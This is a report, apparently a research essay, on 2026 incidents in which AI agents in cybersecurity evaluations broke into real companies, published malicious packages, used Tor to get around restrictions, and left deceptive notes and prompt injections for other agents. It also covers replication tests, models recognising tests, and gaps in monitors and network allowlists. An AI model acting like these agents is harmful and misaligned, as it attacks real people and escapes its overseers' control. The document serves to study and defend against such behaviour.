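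Some messages left for agents are meant to mislead them. Willison describes a diagram from AISI's technical report that includes a fake bot message the Mythos 5 agent left for the next AI agent to read. In it, Mythos 5 falsely claimed that the malicious change had approval and only needed to be merged. Mythos 5 also hid instructions in a GitHub discussion to manipulate any coding assistant that read them, a technique known as prompt injection.

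The offer of collaboration and the false approval would both appear on GitHub as ordinary posts, so a reviewer would have to work out whether the writer wanted to help or deceive the reader. An agent that finds such a post has the same problem. If it trusts strangers' notes because they look like notes from an earlier run, a stranger can give it instructions.

### What raised the alarm

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test machines through Tor. The agent had used Tor to get around network restrictions on GitHub. Risky Bulletin said these were probably limits on the fake accounts, and that the traffic looked strange because the agents already had ordinary internet access and no obvious need for an anonymity network.

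The unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI reports no alarm triggered by the accounts, the messages or the malicious code change. General network security monitoring, unrelated to the test, caught the agent. AISI admits that a dedicated real-time monitor for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

The alarm also depended on GitHub's restrictions on the agent. Without them, the agent would have had less reason to use Tor, and AISI might not have looked at the transcripts until much later. An agent that opened one account and saved a few progress notes might never have run into those restrictions, so the time before this alarm is a poor guide to how long quieter activity would have gone unnoticed.

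Some members of the public almost certainly became suspicious before AISI did. One user tested the code in an isolated environment, a wise precaution because the agent briefly gained access to that environment. A commenter warned on GitHub that the code contained malware, and the agent argued back before AISI stopped it. The commenter presumably didn't know that the account belonged to an agent in a government test, and AISI wasn't watching the page. If AISI had given its agents accounts that listed its name and a contact address, and had blocked them from creating others, a warning like that might have reached the people running the test.

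Within minutes of the Tor alert, the team running the test began reading the agent's activity and found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. Over the following days, staff reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans of the transcripts and manual reading.

None of this affected what was already on GitHub. AISI reported the activity to GitHub, which confirmed that some of it had violated the site's terms of service. By the time AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert, the two had removed what the agent had left and notified the users it had dealt with. In the malware study by Yao and colleagues, GitHub took an average of 103 days to respond to reports. GitHub may respond faster to a government institute than to a university, but AISI also had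 the agents' transcripts, which showed what they had created and where.

AISI later checked about 40,000 older transcripts, containing almost four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. By October, it had also tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

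AISI's explanation of the agents' behaviour partly matches OpenAI's. The challenge was hard, and in several runs a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe it had to go outside the task to succeed. But agents in other runs had all the instructions they needed and still went outside it. This weakens the case for concentrating on tasks that no model has solved, since an operator who watched only those would have missed some of the AISI runs. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. However, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that an explicit instruction not to attack didn't always stop Mythos 5 in later simulated replays.

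### Anthropic's search through old runs

AISI caught its agents while they were still running, whereas Anthropic found its cases by reviewing old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review began on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day.

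The incidents involved six runs, all in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic had told the agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

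In the remaining run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the agent had set up, and the agent used them to get further into the company's systems.

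PyPI's security systems then removed the package. This is the clearest example in Anthropic's disclosures of a public service dealing with an agent's upload without help from the operator. But PyPI was looking for harmful code, which a text file of progress notes does not contain. The removal also did not lead Anthropic to the agent. A new account with a free email address had published the package, so PyPI had little reason to suspect that an AI company was involved.

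The run's transcript contained a much better clue, because Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", before persuading itself that it was in a simulation. A person or program reading that passage at the time could have stopped the upload. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped.

Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published its account, and they hadn't detected the activity either. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unrecognised for about three months.

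The first search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search used AI agents to look through the transcripts to save time, and that it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while preparing material for METR. One of them contained an intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 from January, seven months earlier.

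Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or roughly 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is a useful but weak check on the scan. If the scan missed one serious incident in five, it would still have about a 41% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the scan. The result makes it unlikely that there were dozens of other serious break-ins, but the scan could have missed one or two.

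Anthropic separately ran automated monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in tests using Anthropic's own sandbox tools, no model broke through the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Models exploited various configuration mistakes but did not compromise any system outside the sandbox.

### The October disclosure and a two-month delay

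Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour in a wider range of work. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

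Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and considered these cases much less serious than the earlier intrusions. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026 that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

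That delay includes both the time Anthropic took to find the submission and the time it took to tell the police. Better monitoring would help the company find submissions sooner, but the time it takes to report them depends on who has the authority to contact an outside organisation and how soon they use it. The spam label may have prevented harm, but it also left the police with little reason to ask who had sent the tip.

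### How many of these cases involve stored state

Only the AISI incident clearly shows one agent leaving material on a public service and agents in separate runs using it. In the PyPI case, the agent also left code on a public registry and credentials at a collection point, but it did so to attack a target during the same run. Another agent could have found the package during the hour it was online, though nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that one did.

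The link-shortening cases are borderline. A shortening service stores the full address behind each link, so an agent that uses one leaves a small record there. OpenAI's agents had used such records to hold stolen data, while Claude, by Anthropic's account, was only trying to load a page. The false police tip also left a record on someone else's computer, but a tip form is a poor place to store notes because the sender normally can't read the tip again.

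The Opus 4.7 runs and the research model's run were intrusions, and Anthropic doesn't describe anything those agents left for later use. Noqta reports that an OpenAI model in another of Irregular's tests also broke into a real website, which it mistook for its fictional target, and used credentials it found there. Noqta doesn't describe anything that model left for later use either.

OpenAI's later disclosures probably add at least one case of storage. In September, the company published six reports on misbehaving models, and Kovacs says the behaviour they describe includes uploading data publicly. Later runs can access anything an agent uploads publicly, whatever the reason for the upload.

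Storage therefore appears in a minority of these cases, usually alongside something more alarming. It may be uncommon, or it may be underreported, because Anthropic was searching for unauthorised access to real systems and AISI started its investigation because of Tor. For example, if Claude had saved PROGRESS.md to a stray repository in one of the 481 million transcripts, the scan could have flagged the web address and the reviewing model could have correctly classified the incident as not serious.

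### Why the counts can't give a rate

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), while Anthropic's first search found intrusions in 6 of 141,006 runs (about one in 23,500). Both sets include Mythos 5, and most of the difference probably comes from what each organisation tested and counted. AISI gave every agent internet access and counted any action outside the scope of the test. Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, and many of the runs it searched may have had no working connection. Neither figure measures how often agents do these things in ordinary work.

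Even within AISI's test, the runs weren't independent. The Sol agent might have done nothing wrong if it hadn't found another agent's token. Calculations of statistical uncertainty normally assume that one run doesn't affect the next, and stored state breaks that assumption. It can also make the test misleading, because an agent that solves a challenge using another agent's accounts and files might not have solved it alone.

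In its summary, AISI appears to report that only one of the 43 Mythos 5 runs left material meant for other agents. If so, the rate is about 2%, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 0.1% to about 12%. The share of runs that used such material could be higher, since AISI says that more than one later agent did so. Counting only the agents that left material would understate the problem, because a single agent that writes good instructions can change the behaviour of many others.

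METR gathered incidents from across the industry in August 2026. A list like this is useful for learning what agents have done and how people noticed, but it can't show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many runs had no incident or had one that went unrecorded. Companies that search their transcripts and publish the results will also contribute more cases than companies that don't look.

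The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched 183,000 public transcripts, so any rate calculated from them applies only to transcripts that somebody made public. People are more likely to share an exchange in which an AI system did something strange, which would make misbehaviour look too common. Users may also post only the conversation and leave out the tool calls, where an upload to GitHub would appear, so the collection could miss most unsanctioned storage. Adding more transcripts of the same kind wouldn't correct either problem.

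An operator could calculate a meaningful rate of unauthorised uploads for its own agents by choosing a set of runs in advance, recording every upload, and checking each one against what it had authorised. It would have to count harmless uploads as well, including all progress files.

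## Controlled tests of whether agents store state and spread

A controlled test can show whether an agent can keep itself running or its notes stored outside the sandbox, whether it does so unasked, and whether its operator would notice. The company worried about PROGRESS.md needs all three answers, because an agent that can create a stray repository may never do it, and one that does it often is less of a problem if somebody sees it the same day.

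Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether agents can store state and spread. The incidents of 2026 led to a burst of work on whether agents tend to do so. Researchers have done much less work on whether the operator would notice, and most of it applied monitors to past incidents.

### Whether agents can copy themselves

Early tests measured replication, which is far more ambitious than saving a file. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested agents on autonomous tasks in 2023. According to the benchmark *SOCK* (2025), these agents could complete simple but risky operations and outline plausible plans for harder ones, but struggled to carry out long tasks. *SOCK* sorts models into levels of replication and persistence based on what they can do from a command line. It also cites later work in which more capable models tended to get further.

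The UK's AI Security Institute tracks the same ability over time in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which has a category for "simplified self-replication" alongside simplified AI research and the basic skills that both depend on. Simplified tasks leave out some of the difficulties of real self-replication, so passing them is only a partial warning.

*Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs*, a page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists some rough figures for newer models from May 2026.

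| Model | Released | Total runs | Runs without a refusal | Rate of responding copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 47 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 37 | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 85 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 36 | 33% |

The page doesn't define the last column, but the rates seem to leave out refusals, because no whole number of successes out of 40 rounds to 81%, while 29 out of 36 does. If so, GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 12 of its 82 runs, or about 15%, and refused more often than it tried.

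The page omits how much help the agents had and what they copied. The models ran through their developers' programming interfaces, so they presumably copied the agent's software or some other model rather than their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. I take the table as a sign that this ability rose quickly within a year, but I wouldn't rely on any single figure.

Definitions of replication also vary a lot. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as self-replicating only if it deploys a complete working replica, including the weights, on other machines without human supervision. METR's standard for autonomous replication also required the agent to earn money and buy computing power with it. An agent could fail all of these tests and still save its notes on GitHub, which takes a login and a few commands. There is now little doubt that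 agents can store state, since product manuals include instructions for agents to keep notes, and agents in 2026 found several places to save them.

### Whether they do it unasked

The 2025 edition of the same risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tests whether an agent will copy itself without being asked. The task never mentions replication, because a test that requests it can't show whether the agent would have done it anyway. The agent manages services on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that share work, where heavy demand or a shortage of resources may give it a reason to start copies of itself. The testers made sure the assigned tasks were achievable, so that the agent wouldn't misbehave only because it had no other way to complete them.

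The 2026 edition added a threat in which an automated process periodically scales down the services the agent has deployed to reclaim resources. The test measures whether the agent responds by replicating.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which also uses realistic production tasks, found that models with identical success rates at replication could differ greatly in risk. A capability score is therefore a poor substitute for testing how likely a model is to replicate. Prompting for structured reasoning reduced uncontrolled copying, and pressure to survive could override a model's safety training.

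Starting another copy of a service is often the right response to heavy demand, just as writing a progress file such as PROGRESS.md is often good practice. A tester therefore has to decide how many copies, or which locations, the operator would have accepted, and the measured rate depends on that decision.

### Whether agents respond to one another's notes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more direct test of shared state, run before the model's release. OpenAI built a browsing task in which the agent had no internet connection but could reach a simulated message board. Messages already on the board encouraged the agent to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access.

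GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84% and followed the improper instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to draw out this behaviour, so the 52% doesn't indicate how often Sol would do it in ordinary use. But the test shows that some agents will follow instructions left by a stranger, which is why the false approval message on GitHub in July was dangerous.

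OpenAI also checked whether the models showed unprompted interest in other agents. It read their reasoning on hard ExploitGym problems, the same kind that filled the July message board. Sol speculated about other agents and the chance of contacting them in 43% of a sample of its runs. Astra did so in under 4% and arguably attempted contact in 0.2%.

OpenAI concedes that none of these measurements covers agents working for the same user in the same copy of Codex, its coding product, even though it had noticed such agents communicating in internal testing. This is probably the most relevant case for a company with several coding agents on one project.

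The system card also has some evidence about uploads. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Sol and Astra each produce a new one. A monitor then rated the severity of the behaviour. Level 3 covers actions a user would strongly object to, such as uploading potentially sensitive data to unapproved services, deleting cloud data or disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73.

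Flagged uploads of this kind therefore occurred in at most about one in 1,600 of Astra's tasks, since the 34 flags include all other serious misbehaviour. But the test covers only the last turn, so it misses much of what an agent might do over a long run. A list of converted files in a stray repository also probably wouldn't reach level 3. None of these tests measures how often an agent saves harmless notes on a public site without permission.

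### The hundredfold drop

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with its production system prompt and harness, compared with the short, generic prompts it uses when evaluating research models. The system prompt contains the standing instructions a model receives before any task, and the harness is the software that carries out the model's tool calls.

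The company's technical report attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another. The company changed the prompt and the harness together, so it is unclear which caused the drop. The report also doesn't give the starting rate, and a hundredth of a high rate can still be a problem.

A related test in the system card gives some idea of how high the starting rate might have been. OpenAI chose the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a honeypot in the surrounding test system, a second copy of the answer that a well-behaved agent should leave alone. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. If the hundredfold drop applied to that figure, about 0.55% of runs would still include an attack, or 110 among 20,000 agents. A single agent started the main message board in July.

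Astra made no attempt on the honeypot and solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on honeypot exercises, though it did penalise cheating in other training tasks. It also warns that two planted services in unusually hard security challenges are limited evidence about behaviour in other settings.

AISI's own tests, described in the system card, also suggest that instructions affect whether an agent stays within its task. AISI gave Astra simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra also tried to ask for permission in 81% of runs, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

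These results are encouraging for an operator who can state exactly where an agent may write. But they concern attacks, and nobody has shown that a rule such as "save files only to this branch" works equally well against an agent's habit of taking notes.

### Replaying the July attack

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) used a different method to study why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software maintainer on GitHub. The researchers resumed the original transcript from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, edited the agent's compaction summary, and let the run continue for up to 50 turns. A language model with no internet access simulated GitHub and everything else the agent tried to reach.

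The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In separate trials, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task. After about four edits, it said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the model resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with 16 edits.

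They then added a section to the summary telling the agent not to attack, and the attacks fell to 3 in 25. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction clearly had an effect that the evidence alone did not. The researchers note that such limits usually appear in the operator's prompt, which might carry more weight than a summary.

That summary is a kind of stored memory. Mythos 5 read in notes, supposedly from its own earlier work, that the target was real, but it acted as if the notes made no difference. An operator can't assume that writing a fact into an agent's memory file will change how the agent acts.

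Mythos 5 wasn't the only model whose actions didn't match its answers. Every model in this experiment except Opus 5.5, six of the seven, often attacked under conditions where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models. Still, asking an agent about its intentions looks like a bad way to predict whether it will create an unauthorised repository.

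Anthropic ran similar experiments on its own incidents. Clearer signs that the situation was real didn't meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour there either, but unambiguous evidence did make it stop. AISI's results may have differed because its 16 edits were less conclusive than Anthropic's evidence.

Anthropic also reran the transcript in which the research model had stopped its attack after realising that the company was real. In most reruns, the model kept attacking. Its good behaviour in the original transcript may have been luck, and a single bad transcript could be just as unrepresentative. By contrast, Opus 4.7 attacked much less when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

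AISI also wrote 100 simulated security challenges to see whether the July attack was a one-off. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts and named a target. The researchers counted how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than that target.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
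| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |

The 32% for Astra is well above the 12% that its system card implies, probably because the two tests used different versions of the scenarios or counted different actions. The models' reasons for holding back also affect how to interpret the zeros. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as expecting the attack to fail, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. A test of stored state could mislead in the same way if the agent saves nothing only because it can't get past the sign-up page.

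### Simulated websites

In July, AISI tested agents on the live internet, which was realistic but let them harass real people. Later tests have been safer. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models generated all responses from the outside world, so nothing the agent did had any real effect.

A simulated GitHub also presumably starts from scratch for each run, so one agent's repository isn't there for the next agent to find unless the testers put it there. Testers can therefore see an agent try to leave something behind, but they can't see another agent come across it days later, as agents did on the real GitHub. OpenAI's message-board test avoids this problem by using messages written in advance. It measures how an agent responds to the messages, but not whether any agent would have written them.

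As in the incidents, the tests ran without the developers' cyber classifiers, so the attack rates are a poor estimate of those in ordinary products. The missing classifiers probably matter less for progress notes such as to-do lists, which a cyber classifier would be unlikely to block.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects a test may skew the result in either direction. If it decides that GitHub is fake, it may attack a target that it would have left alone in reality, and the test will overstate the danger. It may also behave unusually well because it thinks somebody is checking its behaviour, in which case the test will understate the danger.

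In 89% of AISI's simulated challenges, Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol and under 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left Astra out of the replays. Its 32% is hard to interpret for the same reason, although the attack was outside the task even if Astra correctly guessed that the victim was fake.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested mainly makes the results for newer Claude models harder to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. Later Anthropic models mentioned a possible test much more often and attacked far less. AISI says it can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment rather than from recognising the test.

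Anthropic had a similar problem with its own simulation of one incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time, and only after generating text that correctly described the environment as simulated.

AISI now recommends treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it has recognised the simulation. That seems right to me, because models can wrongly conclude that a situation is simulated when that suits the task. Mythos 5 also said that the people it was deceiving in July were simulated, but they were real. AISI could not establish when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

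More realistic simulations of work should help. For a 2026 case study on whether coding assistants sabotage AI safety research, UK AISI simulated an AI company's internal coding tool. The tested models couldn't reliably distinguish the simulation's transcripts from records of real use, and AISI found no confirmed sabotage. However, it noted that its method might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages research only when confident of success.

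A follow-up came closer to the problem of inherited state by testing whether models would continue sabotage already under way in the work they were given. According to UK AISI, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. A model that rarely starts something harmful may thus continue it when the history it is given already includes it, and an agent's notes can provide such a history.

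OpenAI also tried to make its tests realistic by replaying employees' past tasks. A model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. In the tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement.

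A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in them were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

### Whether the operator would notice

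Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught its three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as causing no real harm.

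Like Anthropic's search of old transcripts, this check covered break-ins the company already knew about, so it doesn't show whether the monitors would detect notes stored in the wrong place.

Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added one.

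Time also limits controlled tests. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before giving its agents wider internal access to Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use, and that long runs with network access were hard to examine in a short review. A short review is especially likely to miss stored state, because an agent may leave a file during the review that no other agent reads until the following week.

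## Network controls and what they leave open

A network control may stop an agent from saving a file on a public site, where a reviewer could miss it. The coarsest control blocks all network access from the sandbox, and the finest allow access to a site only under certain accounts. Finer controls let the agent do more work, but the system enforcing them needs more information about each request.

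Suppose the agent updating the old web application needs the new version of the library and the upgrade guide. Both are on a code-hosting site where anyone can open an account and upload files. Near the end of its run, the agent tries to save PROGRESS.md in a new public repository on the same site. The table shows what each control would do if used alone.

| Control | Library and guide | PROGRESS.md in a new repository | What the operator can log |
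|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Only if the operator installed them beforehand | Blocked | A failed connection |
| Cached copy of the web | Only if the cache holds them | Blocked, if the cache can't pass requests on | Pages and searches requested |
| Allowlist that includes the site | Allowed | Allowed | Site name, time and amount of data |
| Read-only requests | Mostly allowed | Blocked | Type of request and full address |
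| Company accounts only | Allowed | Blocked under a personal account | The refused sign-in |
| Credential for one run and one repository | Allowed | Blocked with that credential | Which run made the request |
| Separate package store for each run | Allowed | No effect | Which run wrote to the store |

### No network

OpenAI blocks internet access by default for Codex, its coding agent. In the cloud version, a setup script with full internet access first installs what the job needs. The agent then starts work offline unless the user has turned access on, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. OpenAI also removes any secrets configured for the environment before the agent starts, according to *Agent approvals & security*.

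Willison described OpenAI's offline default in June 2025 and thought it sensible. It was still in place in May 2026. *智能体互联网访问*, a Chinese version of OpenAI's manual from September, shows that the company kept the default after the Hugging Face attack.

In the example, the setup script could install the library and save a copy of the guide. But if the agent needed a second package partway through, it would have to stop and ask, or manage without it. An operator who takes agents offline should therefore check that their tasks can be done offline, since some, such as OpenAI's spreadsheet task of 8 May, cannot.

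An offline sandbox also makes the network log easy to read. No run should need to connect to anything, so the few attempts that appear are worth checking, even if many turn out to be tools looking for updates.

### A cached copy of the web

Commands that Codex runs on a user's own computer have no network access by default, but the agent can search an index of web results that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI says it uses stored results instead of live pages to reduce the agent's exposure to malicious instructions on live sites. These searches also can't leave anything on a site, because they never reach it. The index may not include recent pages, such as a guide published last week. If the user gives Codex full access to the machine, web search switches to live results by default.

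A service called a cache may do more than return stored pages. OpenAI's WebCache could also forward requests to live sites, including the agents' writes to Hugging Face in May. An operator who relies on a cache needs to know whether it also forwards requests.

### An allowlist of sites

Anthropic and GitHub limit their cloud agents to an allowlist by default. The product manuals are undated and change often, so the table gives the month of each version.

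| Agent | Version of the manual | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | May and September 2026 | Offline after setup |
| Codex on the user's computer | May 2026 | Commands offline, web search from a stored index |
| Copilot cloud agent | August 2026 | Allowlist of package sources, plus the GitHub hosts it needs |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | November 2026 | Allowlist of package sources, code hosts and cloud services |

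Users can change all of these. In July 2025, GitHub introduced settings that let them add sites, drop the recommended list or turn the firewall off (GitHub, 2025).

The central weakness of an allowlist is that it filters by destination, whereas external state depends on what the agent writes there and under whose account. The default list in Anthropic's *Cloud environments* includes GitHub's snippet-sharing site, GitLab, SourceForge and every address under amazonaws.com, which Amazon uses for its cloud services. Developers need these hosts to get packages and other software, but the hosts also accept uploads, so an agent with a suitable login could keep notes on many of them. Codex's optional list of about 70 domains has the same problem, since it includes GitHub, GitLab and Google.

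GitHub's firewall can be more precise, because an administrator can allow a single project's web address and the pages beneath it instead of a whole site. If the library were on another code host, such a rule could let the agent download it and still block a new repository elsewhere on that host. The rule would help less on GitHub itself, because the firewall always allows the hosts Copilot uses to work with GitHub.

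According to GitHub, when the firewall blocks a request, a warning on the agent's proposed change shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer can use these details to tell a failed download from an attempted upload. No warning appears when the agent uploads to an allowed site.

Allowlists also tend to cover less traffic than users may expect. GitHub's firewall applies its allowlist only to programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not to setup steps or MCP servers (add-on programs that connect an agent to other tools and data). GitHub acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy regardless of the network setting, and traffic to MCP connectors goes through Anthropic's servers. An agent may therefore still be able to upload to GitHub when the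 user sets network access to "None".

### Read-only requests

Each web request has a method, such as GET, which asks for a page, or POST, which sends data. Codex cloud lets users block every method except GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant to leave the site unchanged.

OpenAI's manual describes an attack that the read-only setting would stop. A user asks Codex to fix a bug, and the bug report contains a command that sends the description of the latest code change to a stranger's server. The command uses POST, so the setting would block it even if the server were on the allowlist. It would block an ordinary upload of PROGRESS.md for the same reason.

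The proxy can apply the rule only to requests it can read. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), a guide to the version that runs on a user's computer, says that read-only mode turns off one general-purpose type of connection entirely. The proxy can't see inside the encrypted tunnel, so it can't tell whether the traffic is only reading. Blocking these connections is sensible, but some tools that depend on them will stop working.

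A strict rule can also block harmless copying, because Git normally uses POST even to download a repository over the web. The agent in the example could probably still download the library as a single archive. But it couldn't upload its finished code to the approved branch, so the operator would have to make an exception or have other software upload it after the run.

A read-only rule can't guarantee that an agent stores nothing, because the agent can put a message in a web address, and some sites keep the addresses that visitors request. OpenAI found agents in training leaving one another messages in addresses that a shared index page had stored. The rule is still useful for an agent that only needs to read, because it blocks the ordinary ways of saving a file, which an agent saving a progress note would normally try first.

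### Rules about accounts

Some large cloud services let a company decide which accounts people can use from its network. With Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, the company's proxy adds a line naming the permitted organisation to requests, and the service blocks sign-ins from other accounts. GitHub has a similar feature for companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add the line, which is the main practical drawback.

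Under such a rule, the agent in the example could read the public guide but couldn't sign in to a new personal account. It might still put PROGRESS.md in the wrong place within the company's workspace, but that is a much smaller problem because administrators can find the file, see who saved it and delete it without asking anyone.

Account rules apply to only one service at a time, and they don't help with paste sites that accept anonymous posts. They do address the weakness that OpenAI's agents exploited when they wrote to Hugging Face with strangers' tokens. Only a rule about whose account was used would have distinguished those writes from authorised ones.

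Claude Code's cloud sessions have a narrower rule for GitHub, under which the proxy refuses API requests for any repository the user hasn't attached to the session. This should stop the agent from using the API to put files in an unattached repository. It also blocks some harmless reading, since the agent can't download an archive of an unattached public repository from GitHub, though it can usually still read individual public files. Several standard commands for handling issues and pull requests also fail, because they use a different GitHub API that the proxy blocks entirely.

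The proxy does not limit which branch of an attached repository the agent can update. An earlier Anthropic post said the proxy checked for the configured branch, but the November manual tells users to set branch rules on GitHub. A company that relied on the earlier description could find PROGRESS.md on an unintended branch of the attached repository.

### A separate credential for each run

If each run has its own credential, instead of a shared login like the one for OpenAI's package store, responders can identify the run from the store's log and cancel its credential without stopping other runs. The operator needs a system to issue and cancel the credentials, and a credential may expire before a long run finishes.

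In AISI's test, one agent exposed a token to other agents. An agent in a Claude Code cloud session can't do this with the user's real GitHub token, because the token stays with Anthropic's proxy. Users can undo this protection by putting their own GitHub token in the environment's settings, where any command the agent runs can read it. By default, each commit from a session contains a link to the transcript, so a reviewer who finds an odd file can read the transcript of the session that produced it.

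Separate credentials limit only the access the operator grants. OpenAI's agents also used tokens they had found in public, including 14 for Hugging Face on 10 July. An operator's proxy could refuse requests containing an unfamiliar login, but it would have to decrypt them first.

### Separation between runs

Agents can share notes without reaching the internet if their sandboxes use the same supporting service. OpenAI's agents did this in July by using folder names in the package store's cache as notes. Giving each run a separate view of the cache would have stopped runs from reading each other's notes. It would also mean storing or downloading many packages repeatedly, which is expensive for a company running tens of thousands of agents.

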